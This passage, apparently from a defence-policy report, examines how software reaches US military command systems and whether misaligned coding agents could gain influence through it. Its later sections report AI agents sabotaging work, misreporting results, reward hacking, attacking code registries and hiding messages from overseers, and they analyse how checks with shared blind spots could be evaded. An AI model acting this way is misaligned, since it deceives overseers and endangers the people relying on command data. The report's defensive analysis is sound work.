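| June 2025 | 30 | 173 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 45 | 173 | 3.8 |

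The ratios are only a rough guide, since some positions are administrative and the office also lost its contractors. Staff told GAO they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor that stored it had to stop work.

The cyber testing program fared better than most of the office, going from ten positions to five and then back to nine. But one of the two directorates the office closed had covered "net-centric" systems, space and missile defense, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That directorate was probably the closest match for command software.

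Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and described the lost work as redundant. He later argued more broadly for faster fielding: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit, since outdated equipment also puts troops in danger. GAO found an increased risk that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings, but found no confirmed case of this happening.

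Operational tests do find shortcomings. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E had enough data to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found only four of them fully effective. In ten of that year's 28 evaluation reports, it couldn't make at least one of its main judgments because early fielding or early tests had produced too little data.

GAO had already urged the department in December 2025 to involve testers earlier, test in small, repeated steps and get input from users throughout. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department fully agreed with seven. According to a letter from two members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the department had carried out none of them by August 2026.

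The public may learn less about this testing in the future. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed its annual reports from its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official who said that adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. The worry has some basis, since the reports describe untested systems by name. POGO found that the files were still on the site in mid-August, though without links to them, and published copies. The next annual report should show whether the operational test of Block 20 took place, but the public may not be able to read it.

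### Transfer to the secret network

If the factory works on an unclassified network, somebody has to move the package to the secret network. It usually crosses through a guarded connection that passes only approved kinds of files, or an authorized person carries it over on a disk. The staff who run the transfer point, or their tools, check every package's file type, verify its signature and scan it for malware. The staff can reject any package.

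The faulty adapter would pass all of these checks. It is an ordinary container with a valid signature and no malware. The people at the transfer point have no reason to know what a tanker's fuel figure should be, and quite possibly no way to run the software. Their work mainly protects against unapproved files and against secrets leaking the other way.

Better tools could make this a stronger check against deliberate tampering. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* describes Dyadikos, a tool that searches compiled software (code in the form a computer runs) for signs of malice. It takes minutes to examine a file that can take an analyst weeks. Because it examines the finished program, it might have had a chance of detecting the SolarWinds backdoor, which never appeared in the source code. The Army intends it for software from outside vendors and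 unknown sources, so packages from a trusted factory might not go through it. A search for malicious code also wouldn't flag an adapter that leaves out a subtraction.

### AI agents that prepare the approval paperwork

Under continuous authority to operate, the authorizing official wouldn't normally see the adapter, and would return to the system only for a boundary change, a problem or a review. AI agents may soon write much of the evidence for those decisions.

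The department is testing AI agents that do parts of the ATO process, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said they could handle many of the compliance tasks for which people now type out "massive pages of documents every time". The department hopes this will speed up approvals, as automation has apparently done elsewhere. *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026) describes an Army Cyber Command system that cut the approval process to a couple of hours.

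There is a good case for giving this paperwork to an agent. Much of it repeats facts already in scan results and configuration files, and an agent can copy them more accurately than a tired engineer. An official who gets a complete package the first time doesn't have to send it back, and may have time left to ask about the system itself.

Carroll found that officials have been using complete paperwork as a sign of a careful program. This method is poor but works a little, because a careless team rarely produces 300 pages of consistent answers. An agent can produce them for any team within an hour, so officials will need another sign of care, such as an assessor's check of a random sample of claims against the running system.

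If one agent writes the adapter and a second agent uses the first's notes to describe it for the official, the second will repeat the false claim that the adapter converts tanker fuel data correctly. The documents and the code's comments will then be consistent but wrong. Programs can reduce this problem by having the second agent base its statements on test results and settings instead of descriptions, and link each statement to its evidence.

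### Project Gatekeeper

The Army has automated much of the security check of commercial vendors' code through Project Gatekeeper, which went live on October 23, 2026. A vendor logs in, submits code to a version of the Army's development platform on the unclassified network, and gets the results almost immediately. The code runs in a sealed area without access to operational data. Vendors can do this before the Army asks for bids, so that their products are ready when a contract comes.

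Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, hopes a company will be able to log in, commit its code and "get the green check mark from our pipeline" within minutes, Mitchell reports. The company could then move the code up the network very quickly. Vendors currently need a Defense Department access card, but the Army plans to let in the wider public through the government's ordinary login service.

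The Army also plans to add frontier models, the most capable AI models available, to strengthen the existing security tools, combine the tools' reports and help decide which problems to fix first. In November the Army said it planned to work with OpenAI on this (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*).

David Wright, chief architect of the Army's software center, said the idea was "not to lessen the security requirements" but to make the process more accessible and tell vendors immediately what they have to correct. This is a fair reply to the charge that the Army is approving worse software. Vendors will probably fix a flaw they learn about within minutes, but after six months they may have built three more products on the same code. A capable model may also detect logical errors that ordinary scanners miss.

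The reply doesn't make clear what the check mark means. Only a government official may grant an ATO, so formally the mark can be no more than evidence. But an official responsible for hundreds of systems would need a reason to disagree with the result from the Army's own pipeline, and finding one takes time. If officials nearly always follow the mark, the pipeline's settings and the model behind it will in effect determine which systems get an ATO.

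Immediate feedback also makes it easier to pass by trial and error. Suppose a checker misses a certain kind of harmful code 5% of the time, and a vendor's coding agent submits 20 versions. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An honest vendor uses the feedback to remove the fault, so most repeated attempts are a good sign. The Army could check whether the fault was removed by keeping the failed versions and having someone look at what changed between the last failure and the first pass.

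The tanker adapter wouldn't go through Gatekeeper if a government-run factory built it for its own system. Gatekeeper matters more for a system like the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, which combines applications from dozens of vendors and where the same company's model might help write an application and then check it. This is better than no check, because a model can recognize many of the security flaws in its own code when asked. But if the model misinterpreted a military term while writing the code, it may well do so again during the check, so the Army would do better to use a different model for at least part of it.

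### Acceptance by the operations center

The people in an operations center know the most about tankers and have the strongest interest in correct figures, but it is hard to establish how much say they have over a new release. The center's administrators can delay or refuse the new adapter if they install it, but it may arrive without their agreement if the factory deploys to servers it runs itself. The center's staff do have some power over their systems, since their decisions helped keep DOT&E's testers away from Block 20.

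Formally, users influence the software mainly by giving feedback. Programs on the department's preferred route for software must sign agreements in which their users commit to taking part throughout development, and they regularly assess how useful the software is. Such an assessment would probably find the new adapter very useful, because it keeps supplying the fighter planners with tanker data and makes nobody's work harder.

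A simple comparison would protect the center better. Before accepting a release, the center could run a previous day's data through the old and new versions and list every figure that differs. The list would show the store's fuel figure for the tanker rising from 75,000 pounds to 90,000, with similar jumps for every other tanker. A planner would immediately ask where the extra fuel had come from. The comparison requires no knowledge of the code and takes a few minutes of computer time, so the center could repeat it for every release. It works less well after a major redesign, when hundreds of figures change for good reasons.

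### Monitoring and rollback

Once the adapter is running, US Cyber Command's rules determine which logs and other data the program must send to the people who monitor it. They watch constantly, and their tools can shut down a container that behaves as if an intruder controls it. The adapter behaves normally, reading from one place, writing to another and never crashing.

At the air operations centers, even monitoring for ordinary failures is incomplete. DOT&E has recommended since fiscal year 2022 that the Air Force find a way to collect data on the system's stability, reliability and availability, which an old requirement calls for. The recommendation was still open in the report for 2025. Without this data on ordinary failures, the program is unlikely to notice hidden ones.

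To find errors like the adapter's, a program would have to monitor the mission as well as the servers. For instance, it could compare the fuel each tanker was supposed to have left with what the crew reported after landing. If tankers kept returning with less than their reserve, someone would investigate. The idea has some official support, since DoW directs its engineers to develop ways of checking models against operational data, including for safety-critical behavior.

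After someone discovers the error, the center has to get back to a working version. The instruction requires software to have rollback and recovery mechanisms, and programs must show evidence that these mechanisms work. It doesn't specify who may order a rollback or how fast it has to happen. A security officer might want to roll back immediately, while the officer running that day's flights might rather work with a known error than lose the system for an hour.

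The adapter's old version was built for one fuel figure and may fail now that the tanker tool gives two, so the center might have to roll back the tanker tool as well. If other applications have since come to rely on the new tool, it must roll those back too. Practicing a rollback with the whole suite is therefore much more useful than just storing a copy of each old package. On a ship or a remote network, the old packages must also already be stored on site, because the crew may be unable to download them.

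Until a rollback is possible, people can work around the error. Someone could phone the fighter planners and tell them to subtract 15,000 pounds from every tanker, which would protect that night's missions before anyone changed the software.

### What gives way in wartime

These checks take time, and a commander at war may not want to wait. DoW's instruction has no special rule for wartime. A military organization that wants to depart from the instruction requests an exception through an online portal and describes its "alternate approach". The department keeps the details of the process on that portal. The instruction itself sets no deadline for an answer and no end date for an exception.

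A program under pressure may not need an exception. An authorizing official can already accept more risk or grant an ATO with conditions. A team can decide that a function isn't safety-critical and skip the human approval required for AI-written changes to critical functions. The instruction sets no interval for independent cyber tests, so a program can delay one for a few months without breaking a rule. The Air Force has postponed the operational test of Block 20 for years in peacetime. Periodic checks that depend on people are the easiest to drop, because skipping them has no immediate effect. Automated tests will probably continue, since they take minutes and somebody would have to switch them off.

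The 2026 war with Iran, which the US military called Operation Epic Fury, produced a few documented cases of faster fielding. Stanley said the department's War Data Platform, which supplies standardized data to AI applications, took in dozens of new data feeds in real time during the operation, so commanders got information sooner. On a system with a continuous ATO, a new connection would normally go back to the authorizing official. Stanley did not explain how the feeds were approved. Officials may have approved each one within hours, or an earlier approval may have covered them all. He also said his office's general approach is to "get to 80%", test the product, and fix what breaks.

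The tanker fleet also changed quickly. Air Force leaders said the war had "accelerated" connectivity upgrades for tankers, and that it was paramount for KC-135 crews to know more about what was happening around them (Novelly, 2026, *Iran war 'accelerated' key tanker connectivity upgrades, top Air Force officials say*). A better-informed crew is safer and could also catch a planner's fuel error in flight, but each new link adds more software that translates data between systems.

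*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, also used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. This shows how far AI had already entered wartime operations, although officers were using the model, not having it write their software. These cases show that commanders wanted new connections during the fighting and got them, but not that anyone skipped a required test or that a rushed release caused harm.

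Programs could agree on a shortened procedure for urgent releases before the next war. Automated tests and the comparison of old and new figures are quick enough to keep. A release could go to one center before the other 20, and each exception could have an end date, after which the program must run the postponed tests.

Heavy use in a war would also expose some errors sooner. If one refueling in 200 needs the reserve, the adapter's mistake would first matter after 40 days, on average, at a center that plans five refuelings a day, and after two days at one that plans 100. The busier center might learn of the mistake from a fighter pilot who had been counting on the reserve fuel.

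## The argument that coding agents could gain influence over command systems

A tanker adapter that ignores the fuel reserve does the same damage whether the coding agent misread the specification or left out the reserve on purpose. But an agent that made a mistake will usually correct it when someone points it out, while one that did it on purpose might hide the change or make it again later.

### Three sources of harm

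Unintentional errors are almost certainly the most common source of harmful code. They don't all skew results the same way, so one adapter may overstate a tanker's fuel while another understates it or crashes. Good tests and reviewers who know tankers both help.

An outsider can also misdirect an agent, as the intruder tried to do by planting instructions in Amazon Q. Sometimes the outsider only has to make a harmful job look harmless. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. The group had Claude split the job into harmless-looking pieces, which other copies of the model then carried out. In a planning suite, one agent might add a field to the tanker records and another might change which field the fighter tool reads, and neither task would look odd alone. A program can limit this danger by controlling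 who gives its agents work and what they read, and by having someone review related tasks together.

The agent could also be a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Clearer instructions wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent may already understand them. The code may not reveal the aim, so an investigator would need the agent's logs and written reasoning, and that reasoning can leave out the real cause of what the agent did.

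Even with good records, people disagree about which kind of harm occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. That sounds like an honest error, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were not evidence of "misaligned goals" and later backed away from that claim.

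### The argument in five premises

The argument that a misaligned AI could gain influence over military command by writing code has five premises.

1. Coding agents will write much of the code that reaches integration layers.
2. A model in use could have harmful aims and act on them there.
3. The checks would miss the change.
4. The change would give the AI lasting influence, and not just cause a fault that somebody soon repairs.
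5. That influence would matter in a war or an attempted AI takeover.

All five premises have to be true, so the conclusion is less certain than any one of them. If a reader gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the conclusion would have a 33% chance (0.8^5). At 50% each, it would have about a 3% chance. Such calculations are easy to misuse, because splitting an argument into more steps can make it look weaker, but they show how much the conclusion's probability depends on whether a reader finds the premises likely or only possible.

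### How much of the code agents will write

Coding agents write adapters well because adapters are short and convert one written format into another. A team needs more adapters whenever it connects an old application to a new one, and the air operations centers will soon run three bodies of code side by side. The Defense Department also sought coding tools for tens of thousands of developers, but the Army canceled the purchase.

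However, no public source shows an agent writing code for a US command system, and the department's working group advises teams working on such systems to start with agents that only suggest and draft. Even then, a developer who copies a draft without understanding it passes on whatever it contains.

The argument would also work with a weaker premise. Suppose a suite has nine adapters and each gets four changes a year, for 36 in all. If each change has a 5% chance of being written by an agent, the chance that an agent writes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^36, or 84%. One altered adapter is enough to show every fighter planner a wrong fuel figure. A larger share of the changes would matter more for keeping an altered line in place, because an agent that writes one change in 20 seldom works on the same adapter twice.

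### Whether a model in use would sabotage code

The closest real incident happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that testers gave agents hacking exercises with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. Across 122 attempts, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, according to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Willison quotes. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

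In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer, and that the agent then tried to discredit Demir from a second account. The maintainer refused the change. Jia Tan used similar methods on XZ Utils over more than two years, whereas AISI's whole incident lasted four days.

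The agent was trying to solve the exercise that AISI had given it, but it chose the method itself. AISI could not tell how far the agent realized that the people were real. Its choice of method should still worry a military team, whose agent also has tasks to finish and a reviewer to persuade.

OpenAI's agents have interfered with software distribution too. On May 11, 2026, someone uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public code registry for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes them to internal OpenAI agents assigned to look things up on the web. The packages tried to steal users' access keys and ran the agents' own code on a connected website. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the tasks were benign.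 If so, nobody had asked for an attack, which makes the incident more relevant to this premise. But Kitts and colleagues couldn't see the agents' reasoning, so they couldn't establish what the agents were trying to achieve.

In a third incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) looks for a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and AI safety researchers, who mostly see these events as an alignment crisis. Anderson points out that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those tests and had used models with weakened refusals. A military program would presumably leave the monitoring on, but it might want weakened refusals, because a model that refuses to work on weapons is of little use for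 targeting software.

In all three incidents, the agents seem to have been trying to get a good result on their own task. An agent with that aim might cheat to get its adapter past a test, which could lead to a wrong fuel figure, but it would have no reason to favor either side.

### A simulated case of hidden sabotage

The best example of an agent secretly sabotaging work it objects to comes from a simulation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) made Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The project team planned to give a model training that would remove some of its ability to report on itself. Gemini found its own earlier objections in the project's messages, along with a note from the project lead that the decision was final.

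Gemini reasoned that if it canceled the training run, the team would restart it. It found that the program would load any file with the right name from a certain folder without checking it against the approved one. It put a correctly formatted file there with every number set to zero. The run took three hours and appeared to succeed, but changed nothing it was supposed to change. Gemini reported success in its summary and did not mention the file. It disclosed what it had done only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

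Like the wrong fuel figure, the trick puts a well-formed but false value where a program expects a true one, and it causes no error message. A similar motive could arise in military work, since a model trained to avoid helping with violence might object to software that plans strikes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did something similar in 1 of 20, and ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. More often, models interfered openly, by putting a hold on the training run and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs. Open interference with a command system would disrupt it, perhaps dangerously, but people would know what to repair.

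These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would sabotage ordinary work, because Lynch and colleagues searched for a situation that would provoke bad behavior. They refined it mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 runs, Gemini's output also included a remark that it might be in a test, and it may have behaved differently for that reason. But a model that sabotages nothing in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 15%, and might have sabotaged something in a slightly different scenario.

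### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have also argued that their models are unlikely to do such things. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other claims, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all situations without the company's knowledge. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating to reflect uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

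METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

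METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues were judging an argument and did not test whether a model would sabotage code, and their review is not evidence that one has. The review also does not clear the models for military use. Anthropic's report is mostly about the company's own use of its models, and treats catastrophic harm from customers' use as unlikely by comparison.

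METR's reason for reassurance will also weaken as models improve. It already provides limited reassurance about the tanker adapter, because a model doesn't need much ability to leave out a subtraction, though it would need a lot to turn such edits into a catastrophe without getting caught.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

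### Vaid's study of cheating among agents

A model that starts with no harmful aims might also pick up bad behavior from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see how cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade treating test inputs specially and told agents to stop and report if a task couldn't be done. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code return the wrong answer anyway.

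In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents worked in teams and could read each other's submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too. Marking the cheat as rejected helped but did not stop the cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well before the system had accepted a cheat and much less well afterward.

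Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but the models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents where cheating had spread on one problem, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

The cheating agents were trying to pass a test, not to sabotage the program. They left their code where teammates could read it and had nothing to gain from what the program would later do. Every task contained a deliberately faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The study is more useful as a warning about how teams store code than as evidence of sabotage. A military repository is also a shared record of accepted work, so one merged shortcut could lead a whole group of agents to treat shortcuts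 as acceptable. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

This evidence makes it hard to rule out that a model in use could sabotage code, but it doesn't show that any deployed model has the goal of gaining influence over a military. There appears to be no public case of a misaligned AI tampering with a military pipeline, and the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all took place elsewhere. This is weak reassurance, because programs rarely publish which agents they use and successful tampering would not have been discovered. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts and found no break-ins beyond the four it had described. But it was looking for unexpected internet access, and an agent doesn't need that to leave a subtraction out of an adapter.

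### Why three checks may be little better than one

Suppose a harmful change has to get past an automated test, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer, and each catches 90% of such changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of harmful changes, or 1 in 1,000, which would be a good rate for most programs.

Now suppose that 5% of harmful changes are of a kind that none of the three checks can detect. If each check still catches 90% of harmful changes overall, it misses about 5.3% of the remaining changes, and all three together miss about 1 in 7,000 of those. In total, about 5 in 100 harmful changes get through, 50 times as many as before, although each check's detection rate is the same.

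| Checks | Share of harmful changes missed |
|---|---|
| Three with unrelated mistakes | 0.1% |
| Three with a shared blind spot of 5% | About 5% |
| Six with the same blind spot | About 5% |
| Three with the blind spot, plus one that catches 90% of what falls in it | About 0.5% |

The figures are invented, but a shared blind spot could easily arise. If the agent misdescribes the adapter in its notes, it may write the test from those notes, the AI reviewer may compare the code with them, and the human reviewer may read the AI's summary, so all three checks would look for the wrong thing. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family, meaning ones from another company or training program. This helps if the blind spot is in the model, but two companies' models can still rely on the same false description. Comparing the old and new adapters' output on yesterday's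 data would expose the extra 15,000 pounds, because that comparison doesn't depend on the description.

Some evidence counts against the premise. The open-source maintainer refused the Mythos 5 agent's code, and Vaid's AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat. But these changes were crude. The agent's code contained a dropper, a program that installs other malicious software, and Vaid's cheaters broke an explicit rule by writing code for particular test inputs. An adapter that copies the total into the fuel field breaks no visible rule. Demir could also read the public project, but hardly anyone outside a command program can read its code.

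Honest mistakes fall into the blind spot 5% of the time in this example, but a misaligned AI that can read the tests could aim for it. If 60% of its harmful changes landed there, about 60% would get through. Reviewers would be harder for it to predict than tests, since it couldn't learn from the repository that one of them used to plan refueling.

A team's response to catching a harmful change may matter more than how often it catches them. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the team's checks, an agent that can keep trying has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts (1 − 0.95^14). If the team suspends the agent after the first catch, that chance stays close to 5%. But nearly every bad change is an honest error, so suspending the agent for each one would make it unusable. Counting errors by direction is more practical. If honest errors overstate fuel as often as they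 understate it, ten in a row in the same direction would occur by chance in about one in 512 runs of ten, and someone should then investigate the agent.

### Keeping influence after the first change

Influence would mean that the AI could push decisions in a direction it preferred and keep doing so as circumstances changed. A wrong figure that stays wrong until someone fixes it is a fault, not influence. Very little of the evidence about harmful updates shows influence in this sense. The SolarWinds attackers kept their influence for months because they could connect to their victims' computers, which a coding agent cannot do from an unclassified network.

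Code can react to events without outside contact, because it can contain conditions about the data that passes through it. But an agent would often struggle to write a change that both looks innocent and does exactly what it wants. Unlike a missing subtraction, a line that treats one airfield differently from all the others usually has no innocent explanation, and even a hurried reviewer might ask about it.

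The running service's permissions further limit what the altered code can do, and ordinary maintenance removes old code. If a team releases 24 versions a year and each has a 5% chance of rewriting the altered line, the line has a 29% chance of lasting the year (0.95^24).

An agent that maintains the adapter could put the line back, which is probably the best support for the premise. The agent might get the job of fixing the fault after somebody reports it, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils.

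A later session of the agent would need the same aim to restore a line on purpose, though, and agents generally start each task with no memory of earlier ones apart from notes. Vaid found that in one continuous conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, close to the baseline. An aim that depends on what an agent has just read may therefore fade quickly. It would return in every session if it came from the model's training, but nobody has shown that a deployed model has an aim of this kind.

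OpenAI's agents lasted longer than this comparison suggests. Anderson reports that during the Hugging Face incident they left messages for each other in the names of files inside a company tool. OpenAI cleared this message board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anything that agents can write to and later agents can read, such as a persona file, a code comment or a shared catalog, could serve the same purpose. A program can clear or review those places, and it can assign a person or a different company's model to repair a suspicious fault.

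### What the influence would be worth

Bad planning data would be more dangerous in a war, because planners would have less time and more aircraft would be flying. A wrong fuel figure could reduce the number of missions an air force can fly, or increase its losses, without anyone suspecting the software.

Commanders, however, don't rely only on what their screens show. They talk to squadrons, compare reports and keep some forces in reserve because they expect plans to fail. An officer who sees three tankers come home short of fuel will stop trusting the planned figures, possibly long before a programmer traces the error to the adapter. The more a false figure matters to the fighting, the harder people will look at it. This is less true of figures that nobody can check against events, such as an estimate of what an enemy unit will do.

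An AI takeover is an attempt by AI systems to take control of important decisions from people in a way that people can't reverse. Anyone resisting it would need working communications and an accurate picture of their own forces. An AI with control over command software could therefore benefit without commanding any aircraft, since a few hours of confusion at the right moment might be enough.

Those few hours would require many failures at once. There are 21 air operations centers, the Army's new battlefield command system draws on more than 60 vendors, and the services have separate software factories. Suppose a serious disruption needs false data in four systems, and a harmful change has a 5% chance of getting into each. If the four chances are independent, the probability that all four changes get in is about 6 in a million (0.05^4). If the four vendors use the same model and similar checks,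 the chances are correlated, and the probability could be as high as 5%. Having many suppliers protects the military only if they use different models, which officials could check in the records of AI tools that the department now requires.

Separate copies of a model would also have to act alike, which Anderson argues they might do without any long-term plan. If something in their environment leads one copy to misbehave, others with the same training are likely to do the same when they encounter it, especially if they work in the same large repository. In the Hugging Face incident, agents justified the attack to themselves by noting that their peers were doing it. Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate this kind of sudden misbehavior, but accepts that it is less dangerous than coordinated scheming.

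For command software, this supports only half of the premise. Copies of one model could well make similar harmful edits in several programs. But a takeover attempt needs the edits to take effect at the same time, and they would pass through different reviews and reach the field in different months. The agents would have few places to leave each other messages, because contractors keep separate repositories. Similar edits are also easier to discover, because a team that finds one knows what to look for in the others. The groups of agents seen so far have had modest goals. OpenAI's agents kept looking for the answers to their evaluation even after breaking into another company.

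### Compared with letting an AI give orders

The military could also give an AI influence directly, by letting it issue or change orders under its own account. Such an AI might redirect a tanker or publish part of the air tasking order, with or without an officer's confirmation.

| | Changing code | Giving orders |
|---|---|---|
| Who else has to act | Reviewers and the people who control deployment | Nobody, or an officer who confirms |
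| What the AI knows at the time | The specification and test data | The current situation |
| What it can change | Every record of one kind | Any order that its permissions allow |
| Who might notice | Someone with a second source for the figure | The unit that gets a strange order |
| How to stop it | Find and replace the code, then correct the stored data | Close the account |

A misaligned AI could do far more with permission to give orders than with permission to write code. It could respond to events within seconds, choose when to act, and try something else if the first attempt failed. To act through code, it would have to decide weeks ahead and get the code past several people, and the plan would work only if the situation it had prepared for arose. If only one more safeguard can be added, it should go on the permission to give orders.

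Authority to give orders and indirect write access also differ in how an AI would get them. Somebody has to decide to let an AI give orders, and that decision would draw the attention of generals, lawyers and quite possibly Congress. A software team could grant indirect write access just by letting a coding agent submit merge requests, and the officers who use the software might never hear about it. Closing the agent's account later wouldn't remove the code it had already written.

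A command system might eventually use AI both to maintain the code for its shared data store and to recommend orders from that data. If the same model did both, its misunderstandings or aims could affect an order and the data that seem to support it. Using different companies' models for the two tasks would reduce that danger, but the program would then have two suppliers to vet.
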